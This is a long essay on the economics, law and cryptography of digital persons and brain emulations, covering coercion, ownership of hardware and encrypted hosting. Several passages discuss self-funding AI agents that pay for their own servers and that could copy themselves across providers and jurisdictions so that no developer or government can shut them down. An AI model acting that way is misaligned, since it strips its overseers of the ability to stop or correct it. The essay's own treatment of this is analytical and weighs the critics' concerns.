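England is a problem for Domar's theory, because the Black Death made workers scarce there after 1348 but serfdom did not come back. Domar had to use politics to explain why. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that landlords coerced more where labour was scarcer relative to land, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. All the villages belonged to one serf society, so the comparison is better evidence about how scarcity affected the severity of serfdom than about whether scarcity creates it.

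*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains why scarcity of labour can either increase or reduce coercion. In its model, an employer offers a worker a contract and at the same time chooses how much to spend on means of force. If she refuses, she gets v − g, where v is what she could get elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do before she escapes. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. An employer who wants effort has to pay for success, and so pays more often when effort is high. Force makes refusal worse, which lets the employer pay less, and this saves the most when the employer would otherwise pay often.

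It follows that coercion raises effort, and that more productive employers use more of it. Workers with better options elsewhere face less coercion and work less hard. Coercion always lowers total welfare, because employers spend resources on force to move benefits from workers to themselves. When labour becomes scarce, goods cost more, which makes extra effort more valuable and encourages coercion. Scarcity can also raise what workers could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger.

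Whether forcing ems to work would pay depends a lot on whether they can leave their hosts. High wages at other firms improve a free bookkeeper's alternatives, but they don't help an em bookkeeper whose host won't transmit her state. Her host can also easily do her great harm. If she can't leave, early scarcity would make her labour more valuable without improving her position.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also explain why coercion is rare in work that requires skills specific to one employer. Learning those skills makes a worker more valuable to her employer, which gives the employer more reason to coerce her, so she has reason not to learn them. Copying would weaken this protection, because an employer could train a willing, well-paid bookkeeper, save her state, and coerce only the copies. Some of the protection would remain, since many jobs require workers to keep learning about customers and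 suppliers, and a coerced copy could refuse to learn.

Force would also be hard to use in the early years if the public and the courts objected, so Caplan's first step matters most when slavery would pay best. Caplan thinks sympathy does much to restrain employers and armies today, but he expects people to treat ems worse than they treat mammals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence includes *Twilight Zone* episodes in which people change their attitude once they learn that someone is a machine, though readers pointed to fiction in which people feel for robots. Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come either from people who expected decent treatment or from people killed against their will. He expects well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. His argument gives good reason to think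 the first buyers would have to promise decent treatment, but it is less reassuring about people who later acquired or stole the copies.

### What docility would cost

Caplan expects owners to avoid much of the expense of force by choosing workers who don't need it. American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks brain emulation would achieve the same result faster. He expects the resulting ems to have little human personality. After checking passages from a random sample of *The Age of Em*, he judged the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted and got 63 percent. He traced half of the disputed claims to Caplan's view that ems would never argue, and would group and organise only on command.

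Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if revolts were frequent and expensive. Such revolts would make slavery costly, and owners who prevented them by choosing extremely docile minds would lose the creativity and initiative that most jobs need. He added that psychologists link docility most strongly to neuroticism, which makes people less productive, but also to agreeableness, which makes them more productive, and to low openness, whose effect depends on the job.

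A rough calculation supports his view that selecting for docility means giving up some ability. An employer who recruited only from the most docile one in ten thousand would be choosing from 800,000 people instead of eight billion. If ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to docility, the best of the 800,000 would be a little under five standard deviations above average, and the best of the eight billion a little over six. The docile recruit would still be extraordinarily able, but where wages are close to running costs, even a small disadvantage could lose the work to a rival.

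### Competition without threats

That sensitivity to small differences also supports a more pessimistic argument, in which nobody threatens the bookkeeper. Shulman argues that in a competitive market even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage of ems outbid the others for hardware, until the others could no longer afford to exist. He expects the advantage to go to lineages whose members willingly end themselves for the good of the group. The bookkeeper could lose her hardware to a lineage that works 3 percent more efficiently than she does, even if her low wages might protect her from an owner whose slaves are 3 percent less efficient.

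The advantage might be far larger than that. Hanson told io9 that an emulation who works eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per working hour as one who works eight hours and rests for sixteen. If an hour of hardware costs $1, a bookkeeper who rests for sixteen hours a day must earn at least $3 for each hour she works, while a copy willing to end after the shift needs little more than $1. An employer offering $2 an hour could hire as many of these copies as it liked, but the bookkeeper could not afford to take the job.

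Shulman thinks training would widen the gap. A lineage could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep whichever learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Ordinary ems might refuse to take part. The lineage could also profit from its discoveries without help from the courts, because its members would agree not to flood the market with copies. If one country banned these practices, another that allowed them might overtake it within weeks or months.

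In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of these gains more cheaply. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it can no longer pay. This would cause some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but accepting them takes much less than devotion to a lineage. Keeping values uniform is also expensive. If a lineage allows only brief copies of one central em, it cannot easily retain what each copy learns, and the em who is best on average at all tasks may be worse at each than a specialist.

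Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that a few lineages would come to run the world. His alternative would not help the bookkeeper much, since she would still have to compete with copies who had agreed to end when the money ran out. How bad this would be depends partly on whether such an ending is a death, which the previous section discussed, but employers would save the money either way.

### Consent by selection

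Nobody in this competition need break a rule against coercion, since every worker might have agreed, sincerely and with full information, to the hours, the pay and the ending. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it. But they deny that consent reliably protects even an AI as intelligent as a human adult, partly because its maker can engineer that consent. The company in Bradley and Saad's story did this to Emma by adjusting her until the company's values felt like her own.

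Their other reason does not depend on engineering workers' minds. Suppose an employer offers harsh terms to ten thousand bookkeepers, and only one accepts. The employer then makes a million copies of her, without altering her mind or lying to her. Market demand for her willingness makes an unusual personality typical, so everyone in the resulting workforce has accepted terms that 99.99 percent of the original bookkeepers refused.

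Bostrom and Shulman therefore add conditions beyond agreement. People who design minds should make and treat them so that they are likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. They also want reproduction regulated, because a firm or state may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel and may create minds whose lives are not good enough.

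Hanson mostly does not object to arrangements other than full control when people choose them freely. Someone who shares this view could fairly ask why a contented workaholic should need the approval of people who would hate her job. If she is content, Bostrom and Shulman's condition about misery gives no reason to object to her life. But an inspector would have trouble confirming her contentment by asking her, since the employer picked her for her answer. A survey of the staff would also miss the 9,999 who refused, because the employer has no copies of them on the payroll.

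## Digital persons who own their own hardware

An emulated bookkeeper who owned the computer she ran on could turn down every job. She would lose the wages, but no employer or landlord could delete her for refusing. Christiano called keeping control of one's own machine "plan A". In practice, several parties can share control of one machine. One may legally own it while others hold the passwords, run the building or supply the electricity, and each has some power over the person running on it.

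### Title, possession, keys and power

The table shows each kind of control separately, as if the bookkeeper had only that kind. Firmware is the low-level program that starts a machine and determines what else can run on it.

| What she controls | What others can no longer do | Who still has power over her |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Lawfully sell or reclaim the machine | The host, which keeps all five powers |
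| The machine itself | Open it, attach equipment to it, carry it off or switch it off by hand | Anyone who can reach it over the network, and the utilities |
| Firmware and keys | Pause, read, copy, edit or end her by remote command | Anyone in the room, who can cut the power or take the machine |
| Power, cooling, network and site | Pause or end her by cutting off supplies, or isolate her | Anyone with the passwords |

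If a digital person owns her server but keeps it in a hosting company's data centre, the company still has physical control over it. Ownership does help if the company goes bankrupt, because creditors could sell the company's servers but not hers.

A digital person without a body has difficulty keeping possession of her hardware. Hanson thinks that the natural body for an em shrinks as its speed rises, so a kilo-em's would be about a millimetre tall and would not stop a burglar. Her speed does give her more time to respond. If a burglar needs ten minutes to break down the door, a kilo-em has about a subjective week to call the police and send her state elsewhere. An hour of battery power gives her about six subjective weeks. She can do neither if the burglar cuts the network cable first.

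The manufacturer may have power over a machine that a digital person owns and keeps in a locked vault. Many computers accept firmware updates signed with the manufacturer's key, and an update could copy her state. She could refuse all updates, but then any flaws that attackers discovered would remain unfixed.

Suppose a digital person has legal title to her machine, physical possession of it, and its keys, and buys power and cooling from a city utility. The utility could pause her, or end her if she had no saved state, but it could not read, copy, edit or rewind her. After a pause, she would remember everything up to the power cut and see that the clock had jumped. Abusing her secretly would take several parties working together, whereas an ordinary host could do it alone.

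A digital person who owns her hardware would also have to do the host's work of maintaining it and keeping out hackers. She cannot restart herself after a crash, so she needs an automatic system or a friend to do it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks may favour hitting many targets with a shared flaw at once, and that hackers who replace a digital population while leaving its hardware intact can take over everything it produces. A thousand people with the same model of home computer would be an attractive target. A professional host might defend them better, so owning a machine may increase the danger from hackers even though it reduces the danger from the host.

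### Alone, as a clan, through a trustee or on a lease

Individual ownership gives a digital person the most direct control, but it suits the em economy poorly. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and a copy that lasts an hour has no use for its own hardware. A digital bookkeeper who ran spurs on her own machine would be their host. Hanson also expects firms to locate employees at the firm, and a client may not want its accounts on a machine it can't inspect. The bookkeeper might therefore keep one instance on her own machine and send another to work on the employer's hardware. No other hardware owner could delete the first instance, but the second would be as exposed as any other hosted mind.

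Copies could also own hardware together. Hanson thinks ems would trust their clans more than humans trust their families or identical twins, and that clans would handle finance, liability and wage negotiations for their members. He imagines clans buying into firms, which would make it safer for members to run there. A clan could spread the cost of guards, engineers and cooling equipment over thousands of copies.

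But the clan would then be the host, and a member who quarrelled with the others would be running on hardware they controlled. Starting out identical offers limited protection, because the copy with the keys has a different job and different temptations from the copy without them. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one keyholder might work on the rest. A clan could reduce this risk by requiring several keyholders, including some outsiders, to act together.

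A trustee holds legal title to property and has a duty to manage it for someone else, so a trust could help a digital person who cannot legally own anything. Beneficiaries normally enforce a trust by suing. If she could not sue, another party, such as a charity, would need the right to sue for her. A trustee who held only the title would be fairly harmless, but one who also held the keys to the hardware would have a host's physical power over her, though with better legal duties.

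A protected lease would cost a digital person the least. The host would keep the machine, but the law would require notice before eviction, oblige the host to send her state wherever she asked, and bind anyone who bought the data centre to the same terms. The host would still hold all five powers, so the lease would protect her only as far as she could prove a breach. Under a stronger version, she would own a sealed machine and rent only the space, power and cooling for it, as companies do today when they keep their own servers in another firm's building.

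### What a machine would cost

Hanson's assumptions are enough for a rough estimate of whether a worker could afford a machine. His economy doubles in less than a month. If investors can double their money every month, the return is r = ln 2, or about 0.69 a month, continuously compounded. A machine that earns rent R each month, never wears out and never falls in rental value is then worth at most

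P = R / r ≈ 1.44 R

so its price is less than a month and a half of its own rent.

Hanson also thinks that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. Suppose the bookkeeper's upkeep is 100 a month, half of it hardware rent, and she earns 105. Her machine costs about 72. If she invests 5 at the end of each month, she has 5, then 15, 35 and 75, and can buy it after about four months, or some 330 subjective years at a thousand times human speed. Investing her savings as she earns them shortens this to about 3.5 months, or 290 subjective years.

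In that case the waiting time, measured in doublings of the economy, is

log₂(1 + R/s)

where s is what she saves each month. The price of the machine has dropped out, because higher returns make her savings grow faster and also make the machine cheaper. What matters most is how her savings compare with her rent.

| Saved per month | Months until she can buy | Subjective years at 1,000 times human speed | Subjective years if money doubles twice a month |
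|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 470 | 240 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 290 | 140 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 220 | 110 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 83 | 42 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 19 | 9 |

The bottom row shows a worker who earns four times her upkeep, the top of Hanson's range, and saves all the difference. She could own her machine early in her career. The worker who saves 5 a month would own hers around the time she could no longer find work, since Hanson expects ems to become uncompetitive within "a subjective few centuries". She could retire on her own machine, but she would have spent her whole working life on someone else's hardware.

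The estimate also assumes that she can invest on the same terms as everyone else. If her savings earned nothing, she would need more than 14 months, or about 1,200 subjective years. A host that ran her bank account or charged a fee on withdrawals could delay her a great deal.

If machines wear out faster, she could buy one sooner, but keeping one would cost more. Hanson expects capital to become less durable when the economy grows this fast. If machines lasted a month on average, the price would fall to about 30 and she could buy one after roughly 200 subjective years. She would then spend about 30 a month on replacements, compared with the 50 she used to pay in rent.

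Her speed doesn't change the calendar time. A bookkeeper who runs at human speed, with wages and costs scaled down to match, would also take 3.5 months, but it would feel like 3.5 months to her. She would have difficulty keeping her job, because the economy would grow elevenfold in that time, and Hanson says ems slower than kilo-ems see their jobs change before their careers end.

At these prices, owning a machine would not make her richer. The 72 it costs would earn about 50 a month if she invested it elsewhere, the same as the rent she would no longer pay. She would be buying security, but competitors who did not care about it could work for 100, which would leave her nothing to save.

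A cheaper option is a machine that runs her at human speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to speed, so this machine would cost about a thousandth as much, and she could save for it in little more than a subjective year. It would be far too slow for her job, but if her employer deleted her, a snapshot sent there the night before could resume on hardware she controlled. Guards, locks and network connections cost much the same for a slow machine as for a fast one, so she would probably have to share these costs with others.

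### Software that pays its own rent

Some programs already try to pay for their own computing. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes the Automaton, which a project named Conway released in February 2026. It wakes at regular intervals, looks for work and checks its digital wallet. It spends less when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Through Conway's marketplace, it can pay in cryptocurrency for servers and for AI models that run on other people's computers, without a human opening an account. At the time, nobody had verified that the marketplace worked at any meaningful scale.

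The Automaton controls its money but none of the machines it uses. Whoever runs its server can switch it off while its wallet is full, and the company that runs the AI model can stop serving it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe this as a stage that software agents may pass through on the way to independence. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs:

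E[R] ≥ C

R is the agent's revenue, and C is its total spending on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They point out that shutting down the server can still disable the agent, whatever its balance.

At the next stage, an agent rents from many providers and copies itself between them, so it survives as long as it makes copies faster than anyone removes them. Each host then has less power over the lineage but keeps all its power over the copy it runs. A bookkeeper who did this would be harder to kill but easier to abuse, since every new host could read her, edit her or keep a copy. Qu and colleagues assume that present language models are not conscious, and they describe these stages as a warning.

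Some current AI agents earn less than they cost to run. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day whose only income came from one job in its second week. Two writing platforms then shut its accounts without explanation, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. This is one anecdote, but Qu and colleagues cite another agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent that owned its computer would still depend on clients and platforms for its income.

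An agent's developers can also try to give up their own access to it, as the makers of TEE_HEE did with the tamper-resistant chip described in the next section.

### Moving out of the old machine

A digital person who has bought her own machine still has to leave her host's, and an ordinary computer cannot prove that it has erased the state she left behind. It could send the same confirmation even if it had already copied her state to another disk. For a stronger test, she could send enough random data to fill the old machine's memory, then ask for it all back. A correct reply would show that this memory now held the random data instead of her state, but it would not rule out memory she didn't know about or a copy the host had made earlier.

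If the host starts a copy that it kept, the copy will remember asking to leave and find itself in the same place. The host can tell it that the transfer failed. Anyone about to move therefore has some reason to wonder whether she will wake up in her new home or her old one. Once the retained copy has run for a day, it has had experiences that the traveller hasn't, so if she insists on its erasure, she is asking the host to end a person.

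The copy also knows everything she knew when she left, including her passwords. She can change the passwords on arrival, but her friends cannot tell the two apart by asking about their shared past or for a code word they agreed on before the move. A friend who visits the new machine in person could confirm which instance runs there.

A retained copy loses value as a worker as its training goes out of date, which would happen quickly in an economy that doubles monthly. Its private memories stay valuable to a blackmailer for much longer.

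An emulation who owned a machine from the start would still face this problem unless she also owned the laboratory that scanned her. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so for a time the laboratory would hold the only record of the person. Someone who wanted control of her own hardware would have to negotiate for it before the scan, while she still had a body and could refuse the scan.

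### States in storage

A digital person who loses her machine and can't pay for another could be stored instead of deleted. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for the most advanced present AI systems, so that people can later revive them and improve their lives. Ideally, they say, developers would save the full state at every step, but this is probably too expensive. The next best options, in order, are to save the state when an instance ends, to keep enough information to recompute that state exactly, and to keep as much as possible for a close reconstruction. They also see storage as a way to be fair to systems that people restrict for safety, because a stored system could be compensated once the danger had passed.

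If storage cost the bookkeeper 0.1 percent of her running costs, as they suggest, she would pay 0.1 a month. With money doubling monthly, a fund of about 0.14, or an hour's upkeep, would cover that indefinitely. Such returns could not last. At 5 percent a year she would need 24, about a week's upkeep, which most workers could still afford.

Because storage is cheap, a host has much less excuse for deleting tenants who fall behind on rent instead of archiving them. But whoever keeps the archive can run the people in it, and they cannot object while stored. An archive of a million skilled workers would also be a valuable target for thieves.

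Compulsory storage would conflict with the right to end oneself, since a person who wanted to end permanently would need every saved state deleted. If she owned her machine, she could delete the copy on it herself without relying on a host's promise, but she would still have to trust anyone who held a backup.

### Whether the law would let her own anything

Today a court would probably not recognise a digital person's title to a machine, because the law does not treat software as a person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein see advantages in letting advanced AI systems make contracts and own property. An agent with assets has something to lose, so courts could hold it to account. Corporations already own property and pay fines without being conscious. The article adds that a judge could punish a lawbreaking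 AI by denying it computing power, though it is unclear whether such penalties would change an AI's behaviour.

Qu and colleagues discuss a narrower legal status, under which people could sue an agent, fine it and require it to carry insurance. They worry that full personhood would let developers shift blame onto their software, so they would keep the developers liable too.

These proposals rest mainly on the interests of people an agent might harm. A digital person would also need the law to protect her. If a legal status let courts seize her savings but did not stop a former employer from seizing her machine, she would be worse off than under present law.

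Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. As of September 2026, AI Frontiers had counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and four enacted laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. All four laws rule out legal personhood for AI. According to FastDemocracy's tracking page *HB 849* (2025), the Tennessee bill's companion became law in April 2026. Tennessee's code now excludes artificial intelligence, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from its definition of "person". An emulation is a software program, so on a plain reading she cannot be a person there.

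Newer bills would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent them from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It defines an AI system to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which probably includes an emulated brain. Everything associated with an AI system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bookkeeper's savings would therefore go to a company, quite possibly her host.

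No state had enacted one of these explicit property bans by September. Ohio looked unlikely to do so this year. Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year session. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, which would declare AI systems non-sentient, and a similar Wisconsin bill had not been enacted either. In Oklahoma, a ban on AI personhood passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but stalled in the Senate. The ban's sponsor said he hoped to revive some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states not* (2026).

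The legislators mostly had companies in mind. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop firms from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A law could achieve that sensible aim by keeping firms liable, without deciding what any future mind may own. The article notes that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a scientific review, and suggests a ten-year limit after which legislators would have to vote again. When the article appeared in June, the Nonhuman Rights Project's court challenge to Utah's law was pending.

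A company could own the hardware on a digital person's behalf. AI Frontiers points out that the bans do not settle whether agents that are not persons can run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. The bookkeeper might therefore control her machine through a company. Ohio's bill would largely rule this out too, because it would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. A human who planned to be scanned could instead put money and a computer in trust for her emulation beforehand. Otherwise, if the scan killed her, her property would normally pass to her heirs and the emulation would own nothing.

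### Minds that nobody can stop

Self-hosting removes the host's power to end a mind, and people sometimes want somebody to have that power. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent seeking steady revenue may find crime more profitable than honest work, and that its developers may no longer be able to stop it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the Automaton on similar grounds. According to Christopher, Buterin sees agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI as a step in the wrong direction. Bostrom and Shulman think that misaligned or criminal AIs could be highly dangerous during the transition to advanced AI, and AI Frontiers warns that property rights could help such systems accumulate wealth and power.

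One reply is that police can arrest a human burglar even though nobody has a private power to switch him off. A court could similarly arrest a digital person who buys electricity from the city by ordering the utility to cut the power. The argument for self-hosting is that no single private company should hold unchecked power, which is compatible with powers of arrest that courts supervise. But a mind that can send itself abroad in seconds is harder to arrest than a burglar. Qu and colleagues expect controls by governments and cloud providers to reduce the number of independent agents but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread itself across jurisdictions.

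The danger also depends on what kind of mind owns the hardware. A scanned bookkeeper would start out with ordinary human motives, while an AI system might have goals that nobody understands. It would be hard to justify barring the bookkeeper from owning hardware because of what the AI system might do. Bostrom and Shulman hold that where a mind came from should not affect its moral status, but they accept that there may be strong practical reasons to treat minds of equal status differently in law. They also suggest that restrictions could be temporary, with compensation afterwards. That would be a reasonable bargain for the restricted minds if somebody could make the authorities keep it, but hosts who profited from the restrictions would have a strong reason to say that the danger had not passed.

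Another objection is that a person who owns her hardware could abuse other minds on it. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for an AI creating conscious beings within its own mind and abusing them. A self-hosted person could do something similar by running stolen snapshots or copies of herself and treating them as slaves. Limiting the size of her machine would not prevent this. If cost is proportional to speed, hardware that can run one kilo-em, a person at a thousand times human speed, can instead run about a thousand people at human speed.

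Defenders of self-hosting can point out that people also abuse children in private homes, and that no country deals with this by letting landlords enter homes at will. A commercial host would also be a poor guardian because it could commit the same abuse itself. But an abused child may have bruises or miss school, while nobody outside the machine may know that the copies exist. The case for some kind of outside inspection is therefore much stronger for private machines than for private homes. A later section examines the risks that public monitoring of private machines poses to the minds inside.

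A locked machine could also be dangerous for its owner. If a fault or a bad edit left her in agony and unable to ask for help, no one could stop it. She could guard against this by giving three friends a key each and setting the machine to pause if any two of them used their keys together. The keys should not let them read her or run a copy of her, and she should be able to cancel them at any time. Such a fault might also give her friends no sign that anything was wrong, so it would be wise to arrange regular calls with them.

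## Encryption and tamper-resistant chips as protection from the host

A digital bookkeeper who can't afford her own machine, or who needs to run close to her clients, will have to run on somebody else's. She would be safer if the host could run her without being able to read or alter her. Cryptographers have designed tools that might allow this, and chip makers already sell processors meant to keep a program's data secret from the machine's operator.

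### Christiano's secure home

*Secure homes for digital people* proposes that a digital person, or a programmer she trusts, write a simple virtual home in which she controls everything. Messages from outside reach her only through the home, so she can choose whether to hear a caller and what the caller looks like. She then combines her mind and the home into one program and scrambles it so that a host can run the program but can't read or alter it. Christiano estimates that the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second without adding much to the cost of running her.

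Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program into an unreadable form that does the same job. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum note in *One-Time Programs* that hiding everything about a program except its behaviour is impossible in general. The weaker guarantee is still enough to hide a secret key inside a suitably written program.

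Obfuscation works on a fixed circuit, whereas a mind runs for years. Christiano therefore obfuscates a single step of the mind. The result is a "controller", C′, which contains the person's circuit C and a secret key. The host stores her state in encrypted form, S′[t], and each step goes as follows:

1. The host gives the controller S′[t] and the next input.
2. The controller checks that S′[t] carries a signature made with the secret key, and stops if it doesn't.
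3. The controller decrypts S′[t] to recover the real state, S[t].
4. It applies C to S[t] and the input, which gives the next state, S[t+1], and her output.
5. It encrypts and signs S[t+1], then gives the host the encrypted state and the output.

If a client emails the bookkeeper, the host gives the controller the email and her encrypted state, and gets back her reply and a new encrypted state. The state looks like random data to the host. Changing one digit of it would invalidate the signature, so the host cannot edit her, and without the key it cannot run her outside the controller. According to Christiano, a malicious host could still run several copies of her, return her to earlier states or end her early.

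The scheme also depends on destroying every unprotected copy of the mind, which Christiano can only hope to do, since whoever makes the controller starts with one. A laboratory that secretly kept its original scan would not need to break the encryption.

Even a perfectly encrypted home has to accept messages, and a host could send trillions of malformed ones to find a bug that reveals the digital person's code. Christiano thinks that with present software engineering this attack would defeat any home that wasn't extremely simple, although he expects that writing a secure home will eventually be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. Someone might also talk her into giving away her own code, so he suggests a home that doesn't let her read it. One reader of the post noted that a host could train a model on her incoming and outgoing messages until it imitated her well, then practise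 manipulating the imitation. Encryption can't prevent this, because the replies of a digital bookkeeper, for example, have to leave the home to be useful.

### What hiding a mind would cost

Christiano estimated in 2021 that obfuscation slows a program by a factor of about ten billion. On hardware that could otherwise run the bookkeeper at human speed, an hour of her life would take more than a million years to compute. He therefore suggested obfuscating only a small controller and protecting the rest of the computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. He guessed that this would eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

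Homomorphic encryption alone can't keep a hosted person's thoughts private, because someone has to decrypt her replies. Anyone with the key, whether the host or a friend, could read her thoughts as well. An obfuscated controller can hold the key and release only the replies. It can also check that the host did the calculation correctly, which encryption alone does not show. In Christiano's design, the host would supply a proof that it had followed the program, and the controller could check this proof with much less work than repeating the calculation. He would not be surprised if further research reduced the computational overhead of the whole scheme to a factor of two, but he also thought that a factor of 10 or 10,000 was quite plausible.

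*Accelerating FHE with ASICs* (Genise, 2022) put the slowdown for homomorphic encryption in software at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Graphics processors have since reduced it. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared encrypted and unencrypted versions of an image classifier and two language models on Nvidia chips. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that plans encrypted calculations automatically, and ran the larger language model about four times faster than *Cerium* on the same type of chip. The table shows single-chip results. The language models process 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the slowdown in the last row compares *TurboFHE*'s encrypted time with *Cerium*'s unencrypted time.

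| Task | Chip | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 classifies a small image | B200 | 0.002 s | 0.456 s | about 230 |
| BERT-Base processes a text | B200 | 0.005 s | 28.3 s | about 5,700 |
| Llama-3-8B processes a prompt | B200 | 0.02 s | 241 s | about 12,000 |
| Llama-3-8B with the newer software | H100 | 0.03 s | 94.5 s | about 3,000 |

The small image classifier is already within Christiano's range, but the language models are still outside it. Using more chips shortens the wait but costs more. With eight H100s, the newer software takes 25.3 seconds and uses about twice as much chip time as it does with one.

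These tests probably understate how much computation it would take to hide a person. Jayashankar and colleagues encrypted the user's question but left the model's weights readable. Much of what makes an emulated bookkeeper who she is would be in the equivalent of those weights, so they would need encryption too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. The method they used can only add, multiply and shift numbers along a list, so programmers have to approximate every other operation. A neuron that fires once its input passes a threshold would be awkward to approximate. The computer also has to refresh encrypted numbers after a limited number of multiplications, which takes a lot of computation, and the Llama calculation needed 5,890 refreshes.

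Special-purpose chips may help by speeding up computation on encrypted data. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Intel's experimental chip does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. The server processor was also working on encrypted data, so the figures don't show how close the chip comes to the speed of ordinary computing.

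Obfuscation is much less developed. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, obfuscating a circuit with just four bits can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The Ethereum Foundation team behind that work aimed in 2026 to reach 64 bits or more, according to PSE's *Machina iO*. Even a minimal controller would need many more, since a typical digital signature alone is several hundred bits long. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, describe obfuscation as "far from practical". They estimate that their method makes one stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but another stage still accounts for most of the computation. Their security argument also relies partly on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

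A bookkeeper whose wages barely cover her running costs could not afford any of this protection. If, as before, she earns 105 a month and costs 100 to run at a thousand times human speed, Christiano's most optimistic estimate, a factor of two, would raise her costs to 200. Only workers near the top of Hanson's range, who earn about four times their running costs, could afford that and keep working at full speed. With a factor of 3,000, her 100 a month would run her at a third of human speed, which might suit a retired person but would lose her the job. Christiano expects the method to remain too expensive for most digital people.

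### Why software can't stop rewinding

A host that can't read or edit the bookkeeper can still save her encrypted state and restore it repeatedly to try a million different messages on her. She might try to guard against this by keeping a diary or counting the messages that arrive, but the diary and the count are part of her state. When the host restores the state it saved this morning, it restores them too, so she will respond to any message exactly as she would have this morning.

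Checking the time doesn't help, because the host supplies the time. Random numbers don't help either. If the home generates them from her state, they will be the same after every restart, and if they come from outside, the host can choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues state the general rule that anyone can copy a piece of software and run it again. Preventing this requires something outside the software that the host can't copy or wind back.

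### Counters, disposable devices and quantum keys

Christiano's simplest answer is a small tamper-resistant chip that holds a secret key and a counter. Before the host can send the bookkeeper an input x, it has to pass x to the chip, which signs x together with the counter's current value, k, and then adds one to the counter. The controller runs her next step only if the chip has signed the input and k matches the step she has reached.

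Suppose she is at step 500 when the host, posing as her lawyer, asks for a client's password. The chip signs the request with the number 500, she refuses, and the chip's counter moves to 501. The host then restores her to step 500 and tries posing as the client. The chip signs the new request with 501, but the controller at step 500 accepts only a request signed with 500, so it stops. The host can rerun the original request with its original signature, but she will refuse again in the same words.

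Exact reruns do not help the host get the password, but it could use them to make her relive a cruel conversation as often as it liked. It is an open question whether an identical rerun adds to her suffering or only recalculates it. If it does add to her suffering, the counter does not protect her from it.

She can still allow a second instance if she has the public key of another such chip, which will do the counting for that instance. She could also do without a chip by sending every input to a trusted person elsewhere for signing. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, a signer 150 kilometres away would add at least a subjective second to each exchange, because light takes a millisecond to get there and back.

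Another reader of Christiano's post suggested using a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The bookkeeper would regularly post a fingerprint of her state under her name, then wait until many later entries had appeared before continuing. If she found posts she didn't remember making, she would know someone had been running her elsewhere. The host could show her a fake record, but on some blockchains forging entries takes a lot of computing power.

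#### A hundred devices with two secrets each

A chip that signs every input uses its key each time, and anyone who extracts the key can roll back the chip's records at will. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a much simpler device that stores two secrets and one bit recording whether it has been used. When the user asks for one of the secrets, the device checks the bit, flips it and releases that secret. It never reads the other. The device is secure as long as nobody can reset the bit and nothing leaks from memory that the device never reads. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to the cheap, disposable radio tags in clothing.

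In Christiano's version, a trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number n and two secrets, which are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1). At any time, the bookkeeper's controller has a list of the 100 devices that the host must use for her next step.

1. The host supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the step after.
2. The controller applies a hash function to all of this, which turns it into a string of 100 bits that looks random, and shows the host the string.
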